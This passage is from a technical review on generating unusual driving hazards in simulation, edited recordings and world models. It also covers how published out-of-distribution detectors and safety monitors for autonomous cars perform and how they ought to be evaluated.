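All the methods described so far depend on a person to think of the hazard. Aasi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Out-Of-Distribution Scenarios Using Language Models*, used GPT-4o instead. It generated a tree in which each path from the root to a tip describes one kind of scenario. The team then had a language model propose further scenarios, and GPT-4o either found a branch that covered each one or changed the tree to include it. Over 100 rounds, the tree grew from 40 nodes to 77.

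The team then cut every branch that CARLA had no assets to show, which left 22 nodes and 13 paths. This step excludes hazards that a language model might well suggest, such as a fire hose, if the simulator has no asset for them. GPT-4o wrote ten scenarios for each path, 130 in total, and another language model chose the map, weather, positions and movements. The full tree had produced ideas such as a rush-hour failure of all the traffic lights in a busy area, while the simulated scenarios include a plant pot in the road, a police checkpoint and a parade.

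Aasi and colleagues also tried to measure how unusual their scenarios were. They used a text encoder to turn each description into a vector e, and compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The "OOD-ness" score compares each new scenario with descriptions of ordinary drives from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving. The diversity score is the negative of the average similarity between each scenario and its closest neighbour in the same set. For both scores, higher (closer to zero) is meant to be better.

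| Descriptions | OOD-ness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuScenes drives | −0.953 | −0.781 |
| 100 scenarios from the full tree | −0.691 | −0.638 |
| 130 scenarios that CARLA can show | −0.765 | −0.762 |

The scenarios that CARLA can show still differ clearly from ordinary drives, but they are hardly more varied. The full tree's diversity score was 0.143 higher than that of nuScenes, and restricting the tree to CARLA's assets reduced the difference to 0.019. The simulator's library therefore seems to have limited the range of hazards much more than the language model did.

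The printed formula for the OOD-ness score takes the minimum similarity between the new scenario and any baseline description, so it compares the new scenario with the ordinary drive least like it. Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025) argue in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* that such a score can't show whether the dataset already contains the scenario. Even an exact copy of one ordinary drive would be very unlike some other drive. Their originality score uses the closest match instead, and compares the road, the roadside, temporary changes, moving objects and the weather separately.

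Judging by the published numbers, Aasi and colleagues may also have used the closest match. A similarity of 0.953 is far too high for the least similar pair in a varied set of descriptions, but plausible for the most similar one. If they applied the minus sign before taking the minimum, the calculation would select the closest match, and the objection would apply to the formula but not to the results.

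The score measures the distance between texts. Some of that distance may come from GPT-4o's writing style, and the score doesn't show whether the pictures would be unfamiliar to a particular car's software.

Language models can also build scenarios from real events. *Realistic Corner Case Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) describes a system that turns US crash reports and photographs of unusual road scenes into simulations. This keeps the hazards plausible but limits them to kinds that someone has already recorded.

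### Searching for harmful image changes

Testers can also use an algorithm to search for hazards. *SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many candidates, keeps the most successful and recombines them. Each candidate is a combination of changes to the camera image, such as smoke or water on the lens. *SiMOOD* has 15 categories of change, with 175 settings in total. If the settings were spread evenly over the categories, there would be about 10¹⁶ combinations, without counting the order of the changes, which also matters. That is too many to test one by one, and *SiMOOD* reports finding a set of hazards at least ten times faster with the genetic algorithm.

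The algorithm leaves the simulated street unchanged and alters each frame before it reaches the car's object detector. In one case, the detector still found a pedestrian under either of two changes alone, but missed the pedestrian when both were applied, even at lower strength. Injecting one change at a time would not have revealed this failure.

The search looks for changes that make the car's perception fail, whether or not the gate flags them. To test a gate, the algorithm should favour cases where the object detector fails and the gate doesn't flag the failure. Even then, the share of cases flagged wouldn't be a reliable estimate of the gate's detection rate on the road, because the algorithm deliberately collects bad cases. The cases may also be specific to one system, since Ferreira and colleagues tested a single object detector in variations of one fixed scenario. The method also changes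 only the image, so it can't make another driver behave strangely.

### Hazards painted into real recordings

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edits hazards into camera images of real drives from the nuScenes dataset. It defines 21 tasks, each a kind of hazard with its acceptable responses, and sorts them into six families: things that appear suddenly, blocked lanes, tight gaps beside an obstacle, conflicts over signals and traffic rules, conflicts at intersections, and dangers in the road surface.

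Pairing 850 nuScenes scenes with 21 tasks gave 17,850 combinations. A vision-language model selected 3,446 of them as suitable and wrote editing instructions for each camera view. An image editor then added the hazard, with instructions to preserve the viewpoint, lane markings, light, weather and other traffic. A vision-language model reviewed the results and approved 3,181. The team checked 168 of these by hand and rejected five. If that share holds for the rest, about 95 scenes in the benchmark are faulty.

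Because each edited scene is paired with its original, a tester could run a gate on both versions and count how often the hazard alone pushes the score over the threshold. If the gate flags both versions, it has reacted to something else in the street. Luo and colleagues themselves used the pairs to test planners, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. Each of the seven planners drove into the marked hazard area in more than 78% of the edited scenes.

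The labels are less exact than a simulator's, because the hazard has no true position in the real street. Another neural network estimates the patch of ground the hazard covers, and the team checks the result against the images and the task. The edits also change only the camera images, so a lidar scan from the original drive would not show the hazard.

The selection rules also exclude some hazards, because the team rejected combinations that would need large changes to the original scene. A lone hose across the lane might pass, but a whole fire scene with engines, crew and smoke probably would not. The families are also very uneven in size. Signal and rule conflicts make up only 3.6% of the benchmark, or about 115 scenes, because few recorded streets have the right layout and traffic lights. The drives are also recordings, so braking for the hazard doesn't change what happens next.

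### Generated video

The newest method generates the whole drive with a **world model**, a neural network that has learned from video how scenes develop and can produce new ones. NVIDIA's open model, released with *Cosmos 3* (2026), generates video from text, images, other video and planned movements. NVIDIA lists automated driving among its uses.

Waymo (2026) gave the most detailed account from a driving company when it introduced the Waymo World Model in February. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and produces camera images and lidar scans. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can describe a scene in words, set the road layout, traffic signals and behaviour of other road users, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. The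 generated world also responds to the car's driving, as a closed-loop test requires. In long scenes, quality becomes less stable as the simulation goes on.

In November, Baidu launched a similar system called Apollo World. The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports that it can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day and that Baidu already uses it to train its robotaxis. Neither Waymo nor Baidu gave a detection rate for the rare events their systems can generate.

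A text prompt doesn't guarantee that the requested hazard will appear. If an engineer asks for an elephant, someone still has to check whether and when one appears before labeling the drive. The simulated lidar scans may also look right without matching what a real sensor would record. Waymo says it transfers knowledge from ordinary video into lidar, which suggests that the model had few or no real scans of elephants or tornadoes to learn from.

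Generating one version of a hazard also doesn't mean the car can handle the others. According to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on world models and road works, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May because some failed to avoid flooded roads. That was three months after Waymo had shown the flooded cul-de-sac.

### To whom is the hazard novel?

A detection rate for novel hazards is valid only if the hazards are new to the software being tested, which is often doubtful for the older, label-based benchmarks. Bogdoll and colleagues give the example of dogs, which benchmarks treat as anomalies although ordinary driving datasets usually contain them. The dogs are unlabelled because those datasets have no "dog" category. Traffic cones can end up in training data in the same way.

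Suppose an autoencoder is trained on such images. It can reconstruct dogs, so it gives a dog in the road a low novelty score, and the benchmark counts a miss. But the gate has worked as designed, because its training images included dogs. A gate designed to flag objects that match none of the labelled classes might flag the same dog. The two gates would get different detection rates partly because they use different definitions of "unfamiliar".

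Some tests deliberately use "unknown" objects that the network has already seen in training. Following earlier work, Liu and colleagues also ran tests on real recordings in which all vehicles counted as unknown. During training they marked the vehicles as "void", so the network's predictions for them didn't affect its learning. The vehicles stayed in the images and lidar scans, however, so the network still saw many of them without being taught to label them.

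Pretrained vision models make it much harder to certify that a hazard is novel. Developers often take a network already trained on a huge collection of images and train it further on driving data. Even if the driving data contain no elephants, the original collection very probably does, and outsiders often can't search it. AnoVox can guarantee that its training drives contain no cows, but it can't guarantee that a network wasn't trained on images of cows beforehand. The problem is worse for generated hazards. A world model can generate an elephant only because it has learned what elephants look like, and a vision-language model used as a gate has probably learned this from similar data.

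The strictest of several partial checks is to generate all the training data, as AnoVox does, and train the model on nothing else. This works only in simulation, and it excludes most of the models that companies would want to use.

Another check is to measure how far each test case lies from the training data. Software testers call one family of such measures surprise adequacy. *DANDI Diffusion as Normative Distribution for Deep Neural Network Input* (2025) identifies their major weakness as needing the training data, which is unavailable for many pretrained models. The text comparison by Hubert and colleagues needs only descriptions of the reference drives, but it can't detect anything the descriptions leave out, such as a dog.

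Distance measures can also make a test circular. If testers keep only the hazards that one novelty score rates as far from the training data, a gate that uses a similar score will do well on them almost by construction. Some benchmarks of real images carry this risk because their makers used an anomaly detector to find candidates for people to check, so the people never saw the objects it missed.

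If none of these checks is possible, testers can still state which data or classes do not include the hazard, for example by describing it as "absent from the AnoVox training drives" or "outside the Cityscapes classes". Neither description means that the car's software has never encountered such a hazard.

### The methods compared

The control and realism ratings in this table are rough judgements. "Closed loop" refers to what the method allows. CARLA can respond to the car, even though AnoVox and CARLA-OOD supply recorded data.

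| Method | Control | Realism | Label quality | Closed loop | Range of hazard classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | High | Limited by the simulator | Exact setting, but no clear point where novelty starts | Yes | Familiar things in new conditions |
| Asset library | High | Limited by the simulator | Exact for every pixel and lidar point | Yes | What someone has modelled: 178 types in AnoVox, 34 in CARLA-OOD |
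| Scripted behaviour | High, including timing | Depends on how naturally the road users move | Exact timing, but novelty is debatable | Yes, if the script adapts to the car | What someone has scripted: 7 patterns in SDAC |
| Language model with CARLA | Medium, since the model fills in details | Limited by the simulator | Exact positions; novelty judged from text | Yes | Wide as text, 13 paths once simulated |
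| Evolutionary search | High over the image, with failures guiding the choice | Varies with the image change | Exact record of each change | Yes | 15 categories of image change in SiMOOD |
| Editing of real recordings | Medium | High for the street, varied for the hazard | Estimated area, partly checked by hand | No | 21 tasks in ExceptionDrive |
| Generated video | Medium with text, higher with a set layout | High to the eye, uncertain for lidar | A prompt that someone must check | Yes, if the model responds to the car | Widest, but limited to what the generator has learned |

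## What detection rates have been measured?

Published detectors score anywhere from worse than guessing to almost perfect on injected hazards. Their results are uneven on weather, often very good on unfamiliar objects in the road, and poor on social situations such as a child running away from a parent. Some hazards are probably harder to detect, but a good deal of the spread comes from differences between the tests in what counts as normal, what counts as one case, and how the threshold is set.

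### Weather, light and blur

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures, because they can be read as detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. Each gate in the study uses a vision foundation model, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images, to turn each camera image into features. A second model learns which features are common in the Cityscapes training images, and the gate treats an image with rare features as novel.

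The team tried 19 versions of four foundation models, with five ways of scoring the features. The normal test images were other Cityscapes photographs. Many of the novel images were street photographs with fog, rain, lens flare or an object added by software. Because these are edited photographs rather than simulated drives, they test the score but not the car's response to it.

Keser and colleagues use the reversed version of FPR95, so subtracting their figure from 100% gives the detection rate at 5% false alarms. The table shows this rate for one version of each of three foundation models: Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a text description; CLIP, which matches images with captions; and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images. Each is paired with a normalizing flow, a network that maps the features of normal images onto a bell curve, so rare features fall in its tails.

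| Added to the photograph | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 64% | 33% | 12% |
| Heavy fog | 100% | 79% | 30% |
| Lens flare | 95% | 53% | 20% |
| Rain | 100% | 96% | 63% |
| An unfamiliar object | 98% | 57% | 37% |

DINOv2's developers trained it to produce similar features for altered copies of the same picture, which may be why its features change so little with fog and flare. This helps a network recognize pedestrians in fog, but makes it harder for a gate to detect the fog itself.

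Even the results in the Grounding DINO column are not nearly good enough for a usable alarm, because a false-alarm rate of 5% is far too high for a car.

Mao, Jhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving*, ran an older test in CARLA. Their normal images show a town at noon in clear weather, and their novel ones cover ten changes of weather, light and image quality. They report only F1, which combines the detection rate and precision into one number. Half of their test images were novel, so with detection rate D and false-alarm rate F,

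F1 = 2D / (1 + D + F)

A detector that flags every image scores 67 out of 100 on this test, the same score as one that catches half of the novel images and raises no false alarms.

SelfOracle, the autoencoder gate from the Udacity tests, scored 88 or 89 in rain, snow, bright light and altered contrast. At night, in fog and under three kinds of blur, it scored about 60, less than it would have scored by flagging every image. If the threshold and the normal images were the same throughout, its false-alarm rate was at most 25%, according to the score's formula. In that case, it caught at least 79% of the rainy images but only 43% to 54% of the dark, foggy or blurred ones. Darkness, fog and blur remove fine detail, and an autoencoder can easily rebuild a smooth image, so the reconstruction error probably stayed low.

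A detector based on ResNet, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, showed almost the opposite pattern, scoring 96 at night and 67 in rain. The detector with the best average, 84, compares each image with sentences describing anomalous conditions. Someone has to write these sentences in advance.

Results for whole families of detectors are also inconsistent. A 2026 comparison tested nine detectors on three weather changes and four adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to fool a network). The distance-based detectors did best, with the density-based ones close behind. But in the tests by Keser and colleagues, a distance-based detector caught only 12% of the images with heavy fog at a 5% false-alarm rate. It measured the distance to the nearest training images, using features from a network that labels street scenes. Knowing that a detector is distance-based is therefore little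 help in predicting how well it will perform unless one also knows which features it uses.

### Objects in the road

Grounding DINO's 98% detection rate on inserted objects is the best result for objects at a known false-alarm rate. However, an image generator painted the objects in, so the gate may have reacted partly to traces of the editing. A useful control would be to paint in ordinary things, such as another parked car, and count how many of those images the gate flags.

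In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) tested eight anomaly detectors, of a kind mostly used to find defects in factory products, on AnoVox, the CARLA dataset with cows and household items in the lane. They trained the detectors on normal frames and used a release with 1,850 frames from ten road scenes. About 15% of those frames contain an unfamiliar object.

The table gives results for DeiT-Small, the larger of the two feature extractors combined with all eight detectors. Image AUROC measures how well a detector separates frames with an object from frames without one. Pixel average precision measures how well the detector locates the object. Its maximum is 1, and random guessing scores the share of pixels that belong to objects, which is close to 0.

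| Detector | Image AUROC | Image F1 | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Dinomaly | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| PaDiM | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| PatchCore | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| RD4AD | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| STFPM | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| CFA | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| SuperSimpleNet | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

CFA achieved the highest pixel average precision with any feature extractor, 0.68. With that extractor, its image AUROC also rose from 0.72 to 0.96.

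PatchCore almost always ranked frames with an object above frames without one, but it could barely locate the object. Genilotti and colleagues attribute the poor localization to its memory of normal image patches, which doesn't record where in the frame each patch belongs.

The way the frames were split could also explain it. Genilotti and colleagues don't state whether they kept whole scenes out of the training set. AnoVox records ten frames a second, so a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres between frames. If normal frames from the same drive went into both the training and test sets, many normal test frames would be near-copies of training frames, so they would get low novelty scores.

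The frames with the object, by contrast, are consecutive, recorded as the car approaches it. Since none of them could be used for training, the detector may never have trained on close views of that stretch of road. It could then flag those frames because of the road, which would explain PatchCore's excellent image scores and useless maps. Driving the same stretch again without the object would show whether this is the cause.

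The near-perfect image scores may therefore apply only to streets in the detector's training data. The sample of hazards is also small, since ten scenes with one object each cover at most ten of AnoVox's 178 object types. For each F1 score, the team chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test set, and it reports no false-alarm rate for a threshold fixed beforehand.

Genilotti and colleagues examined individual frames and found that Dinomaly, which had some of the best maps, tended to miss tiny or distant objects. It also produced wrong maps on curves. A distant object leaves the driver the most time to brake, but the scores give frames with distant objects no extra weight.

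### Social situations

*SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) presents a set of videos in which the danger comes mainly from how people, animals and vehicles relate to one another. Its 15 classes include a child running from a guardian, a police chase, a bag theft and a dog leaving its owner. Most of the clips come from the CARLA simulator. The team also considered video generators, but the generators' content rules prohibit child characters.

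The test set has 44 clips with an anomaly and 16 without. Three classes appear only in the test set: kidnapping, a child hidden from view, and a collision between a cyclist and a vehicle.

The matched normal clips are the most useful part of the design. For a clip of a child running away, the team generated another in the same setting in which the child walks calmly beside the adult. For the runaway dog, they generated a clip with the dog on a leash. A detector can't do well on such pairs just by recognizing the street, the weather or the presence of a child. In AnoVox, by contrast, the presence of a cow is the anomaly.

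None of the 11 methods the team tested came close to reliable detection:

| Method | What it relies on | Frame AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NP-VAD | Patterns in video features, without labels | 0.57 |
| CLAP | Patterns in video features, without labels | 0.56 |
| VadCLIP | Combined image and text features | 0.51 |
| VERA | A vision-language model that answers set questions | 0.51 |
| VADTree | A vision-language model and a reasoning model | 0.49 |
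| EventVAD | A vision-language model that scores each event | 0.49 |
| LAVAD | Captions scored by a language model | 0.46 |
| FFP | Error in predicting the next frame | 0.45 |
| AnomalyRuler | Rules that a language model wrote from normal frames | 0.40 |
| BN-WVAD | Distance from normal video features | 0.38 |
| REWARD | Distance from normal video features | 0.37 |

FFP is the simplest example of why motion is a poor guide here. It learns to predict the next frame of normal video and raises its score when the prediction is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a child running away from a guardian may move as fast and as predictably as a child running towards one. The prediction error would then be the same.

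That explains why a detector might score 0.5, but seven of the eleven scored lower. An AUROC below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to get lower anomaly scores than normal data. Reversing REWARD's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.63, above every other method in the table. Nguyen and colleagues think that the two lowest-scoring methods treated the anomalies as normal and then reinforced the mistake in training.

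The labels may contribute too, because they mark every frame from the start of the event to the end of the clip as anomalous. After someone abandons a bag and walks off, the street may be quieter than before, so a motion detector could give the frames labeled anomalous lower scores than the earlier ones.

The scoring procedure also made the task harder in one respect. The team rescaled each method's scores within each clip so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. An uneventful clip therefore contains a frame with a score of 1, even if the detector correctly gave every frame a low score. A gate in a moving car couldn't rescale its scores this way, because it would need the scores from the rest of the drive.

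The clips also don't isolate social meaning as cleanly as the team intended. A running child differs from one walking calmly in speed as well as in relation to the adult. Some classes, such as a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, involve sudden motion that an ordinary detector should pick up. And CARLA supplies only 13 normal clips for the 15 classes, so not every class can have its own match.

The small number of clips is a more basic limit. The test set contains 278,354 frames, but frames from the same clip are hardly independent, and each class has only about three anomalous clips. Even if a gate caught all three clips in a class, its true detection rate for that class could be as low as 29%.

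A rough calculation shows what this means for the AUROCs. For a detector that guesses on m novel and n normal independent cases, the standard error of the AUROC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 44 and 16 clips, the standard error is 0.085, so a guessing detector would usually score between 0.33 and 0.67. All eleven results fall in that range. The frames before each event add some information, so the true range may be narrower, but the table's ranking of the methods is still not very reliable.

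### The model that always saw danger

Nguyen and colleagues also showed still frames from the test clips to Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small vision-language model. They took five frames from each clip, 220 with an anomaly and 80 without, and asked four questions about each one.

| Question, in short | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything dangerous or unusual? | 100% | 100% |
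| What are the important objects? | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| What should the car do now? | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| What will each road user do next? | 27.3% | 42.5% |

When asked directly about danger, the model reported it in every frame. The detection rate alone could make this look like a perfect result. The question may have encouraged the answer, because it ended by asking the model to describe the dangerous situation.

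Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model detects the people involved but fails to identify the relationship between them, and that better prompts alone can't fix this. They asked only four questions of one model with four billion parameters, which is weak evidence for such a general claim. A single still frame also may not show whether a child is running towards an adult or away. Much larger models given the whole clip might do considerably better.

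*Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes VLAlert, a system that uses a vision-language model to alert drivers, and includes a test on 2,211 CARLA clips that all end in a collision. The team reports the share of clips with an alert and how early the alert came, and acknowledges that the clips can't provide a false-alarm rate. Because the test has no normal clips, a system that sounded its alarm from the first frame of every clip would get a perfect alert rate and the longest possible warning time.

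### Which results can be compared?

The table below puts the main results side by side, with the best figure from each test.

| Test | Hazards | One case is | Best result | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle's original test | Weather and darkness | A three-second window | 77% detected | 4.6% in normal drives |
| Mao and colleagues | Ten changes of weather, light and image quality | An image | Average F1 of 84 out of 100 | Not given |
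| Keser and colleagues, weather | Added fog, rain and flare | An image | 64% to 100% detected | 5%, fixed |
| Keser and colleagues, objects | Inserted objects | An image | 98% detected | 5%, fixed |
| Genilotti and colleagues, frames | AnoVox objects | A frame | AUROC 1.00 | None at a fixed threshold |
| Genilotti and colleagues, pixels | AnoVox objects | A pixel | Average precision 0.68 | None at a fixed threshold |
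| Nguyen and colleagues, 11 methods | 15 classes, mostly social | A frame | AUROC 0.57 | None at a fixed threshold |
| Nguyen and colleagues, question about danger | The same 15 classes | A still frame | 100% detected | 100% |

Only the two rows from Keser and colleagues can be compared directly, because they share the same source of normal images, the same unit and the same false-alarm rate. SelfOracle's 77% is similar to those figures but applies to windows several seconds before a crash, which is a harder task than recognizing fog in an image. F1 and average precision both depend on how common the novel cases are, so neither can be converted into a detection rate without more information.

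Social hazards are probably much harder to detect than objects, but the difference between the AUROCs of 1.00 for objects and 0.57 for social hazards doesn't isolate that effect, even though both come from the same simulator. The AnoVox detectors may have trained on the same streets they were tested on, while the social clips had matched normal versions and a scoring procedure that penalized success on uneventful clips. Measuring the effect of the hazard alone would require putting cows and runaway children into the same drives and scoring both in the same way.

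Research on OOD detection has had this problem for years, both in driving and in other fields. Yang, Wang and colleagues, who built the general benchmark OpenOOD, wrote that the lack of a unified benchmark often led to unfair comparisons.

### How far each factor moves the rate

Comparisons within a single study show more clearly what affects detection rates, and the kind of novelty can make a large difference. In tests by Keser and colleagues, GradNorm, a detector that uses a network's internal gradients, caught 94% of images with heavy fog but 6% of images with an inserted object. Random flagging at the same false-alarm rate would have caught 5% of either.

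The way a gate scores its features can matter just as much. The Grounding DINO gate that caught 98% of the inserted objects used a normalizing flow. With the same features and a simpler boundary around the normal images, it caught 15%. A reader who knows only that a company "uses Grounding DINO for OOD detection" can therefore infer very little about its detection rate.

Severity had a smaller but still large effect. Going from light to heavy fog raised the detection rate by 36 percentage points for Grounding DINO, 46 for CLIP and 18 for DINOv2. A tester can therefore raise a gate's published rate considerably by simulating denser fog.

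Distance from the training data is harder to separate from the other factors because it depends on the features used to measure it. Keser and colleagues also tested a network with the same design as Grounding DINO's image encoder, but trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With a normalizing flow, it caught 47% of the inserted objects, compared with 98% for Grounding DINO's encoder. The same pictures lay further from normal when measured with one network's features than with the other's. None of these tests increases an object's distance in steps, for example from an unusual van to a cow to a floating sofa.

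The detection rate also depends on the threshold rule. SelfOracle's rate was 21 percentage points lower at its stricter setting. Detection rates can differ by this much even when AUROC is the same. One version of CLIP had an AUROC of 0.94 both on the inserted objects and on real photographs of small road hazards, but at a 5% false alarm rate it detected 47% of the inserted objects and 77% of the real hazards.

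Tuning on the test hazards is less visible because it can happen when researchers choose which model to highlight. Keser and colleagues tried 95 combinations of foundation model and scoring method and highlighted a Grounding DINO gate that did very well on most of the test sets. A developer who had only the real road hazards would have found two versions of that gate almost tied, and might have picked the one that wasn't highlighted because its AUROC was 0.01 higher. That version caught 80% of the inserted objects, 18 percentage points fewer than the highlighted version.

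## Does detecting the unfamiliar mean detecting danger?

Detecting the unfamiliar does not reliably mean detecting danger. A car may drive safely through a scene unlike anything in its training data but fail on an ordinary street. The SelfOracle team allowed for this by counting crashes and departures from the road. Most tests with fog or unfamiliar objects instead count novel images, even if a car would have driven safely through those scenes.

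### Safe in the unfamiliar, unsafe in the familiar

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) introduced the CARNOVEL benchmark in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, and it shows how much the outcome can vary between novel scenes. The team trained driving systems on recordings from one CARLA town, then tested them on hills, roundabouts and oddly angled turns, none of which appeared in the training drives. Each task ran ten times from random starting conditions, which helps because a single safe run may be luck. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

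Hills and roundabouts were both new to one of the team's own systems, which completed 39 of 40 runs on the hills but only 19 of 50 on the roundabouts. A perfect novelty detector would have flagged all 90 runs, including the 58 that the system completed.

| | The car drives safely | The car fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel input** | A hill, for a car trained without hills | A roundabout, for the same car |
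| **Familiar input** | An ordinary lap in sunshine | A lap in sunshine with a damaged driving network |

A novelty gate is unlikely to catch failures in familiar conditions (the bottom right corner), as SelfOracle's results with damaged networks showed. Undamaged networks also fail in ordinary conditions. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, ran a standard object detector on real driving images and grouped the images by weather, place, time of day and picture quality. The detector was unreliable in one group centred on an overcast city street in daytime, but reliable in another centred on a snowy city street. Picture quality may explain the difference better than weather, but few people would call an overcast street unfamiliar.

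Filos and colleagues wanted a score that anticipates trouble. They trained several networks to judge how likely an expert driver would be to take a planned path y in a scene x, and measured how much the networks disagreed:

u(y) = Var[log q(y | x; θ)]

Here q is the likelihood according to a network with parameters θ, and the variance is taken across the networks. CARNOVEL's detection score is the correlation between a system's uncertainty and its infractions over four-second windows. The team also collected 50 crash scenes for each method and checked the uncertainty four seconds before impact. Disagreement among the networks was a useful warning, but the likelihood from an older single-network planner was not. Because the scenes were chosen for ending in a crash, they can't show how often uncertainty is just as high when no crash follows.

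Unlike a detection rate, the benchmark's recovery score measures how often a car completes novel manoeuvres on which systems that ignore uncertainty fail. One version of the team's planner scores each path by the lowest rating any of its networks gives it, then chooses the path with the highest score. It completed 42% of the roundabout runs, compared with 20% for the older planner. Using uncertainty to choose a path can therefore make a car safer without any alarm, and whether a roundabout is dangerous depends partly on how the car responds to uncertainty.

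### Novelty or error?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that testers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. If f(x) is the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal monitor accepts everything inside this set and rejects everything outside it, however familiar or strange the input looks.

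They argue, in part, that novelty has no clear boundary. They brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles by increasing amounts. The network correctly classified 93.7% of the originals and 80.4% of the pictures at the mildest setting. It is not obvious whether those mildly brightened pictures are out-of-distribution, but it is usually clear whether the network has mistaken a ship for a plane.

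The other part is that even a perfect novelty detector can be a poor error detector. The accuracy figures that Guérin and colleagues give allow a simple calculation. Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of original and brightened pictures, and that a monitor flags every brightened picture and no originals. Its AUROC for novelty is 1.00. As a detector of errors, it does much worse:

| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy | Errors caught | Alarms that are errors |
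|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At the mildest setting, four out of five alarms occur on correct answers, and a quarter of the errors raise no alarm because they occur on ordinary pictures. Guérin and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, with 27 sets of novel images, two kinds of network and six monitors. They concluded that very good novelty-detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by novelty detection doesn't identify the one that best detects errors.

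They note one partial exception. When a picture shows something the network has no label for, the network can't label it correctly, so every unfamiliar picture of this kind also produces an error. The exception matters less for a whole car. A car whose camera network has no label for cows may still brake for one because its lidar detects an obstacle.

Guérin and colleagues' proposal is about how to evaluate monitors, not how to train them. For training, they don't dispute the objection that nobody can label a model's errors on hazards nobody has seen, whereas a novelty score needs only normal data. The monitors they discuss learn from the network's own training data, without examples of unsafe input, whichever target the testers choose. Simulation suits this evaluation well because a tester can put a hose across the lane and record whether the car stops.

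But the objection has more force when it comes to setting the threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared thresholds tuned with and without examples of the threat in the final test. They point out that developers who had such examples would normally add them to the training data, so a monitor that needs them for tuning is of limited use. With F1 as the tuning target, the chosen threshold rejected every test image in 116 of 864 trials, which would prevent a car gated by that monitor from driving at all.

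It seems reasonable, then, to use novelty as one of the few signals available on the road, and to use the model's errors to test whether that signal works. But a model's errors aren't the same as danger either. In the system that Salvi and colleagues consider, a tracker keeps a stopped car ahead in memory until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row, and a crash takes five more misses, so one missed frame does no harm. There can also be danger when the detector is right, as when it detects a stop sign on a billboard and the car shouldn't stop. A monitor that checks only for detector errors would miss this case.

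*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, defines a model's scope more loosely, as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate or "safe". For a car, someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and the answer depends on the brakes, the tracker and the traffic as well as the model.

### Comparing the car with and without its monitor

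The same four researchers who argued for judging monitors by errors had a method for testing the whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and calculate three quantities. If S is the average safety score and M is the average score for getting on with the journey, then

- Safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)
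- Residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor)
- Availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard in the car without its monitor, so the safety gain divided by that total is the share the monitor removed.

The team tried this in CARLA, with a scene where a car drives along a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its object detector finds a pedestrian in a marked zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast drops too low or objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. The team ran the scene 53 times with 12 kinds of image disturbance, including smoke, rain and sun flare. In their example pictures, the detector finds the pedestrian through smoke but misses them under sun flare.

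They scored the same monitor in two ways:

| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector error in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good under frame-based scoring. The detector made errors in 24.7% of frames. The monitor caught 76% of these (18.7% of all frames) and missed the rest (6.0%). It raised a false alarm in 6.5% of all frames, or 8.6% of those in which the detector was right.

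Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in 8 of 53 runs (15%). The monitor prevented four of these collisions. It also cut driving time by 80% of the run's length, so the monitored car was moving for at most 20% of the run.

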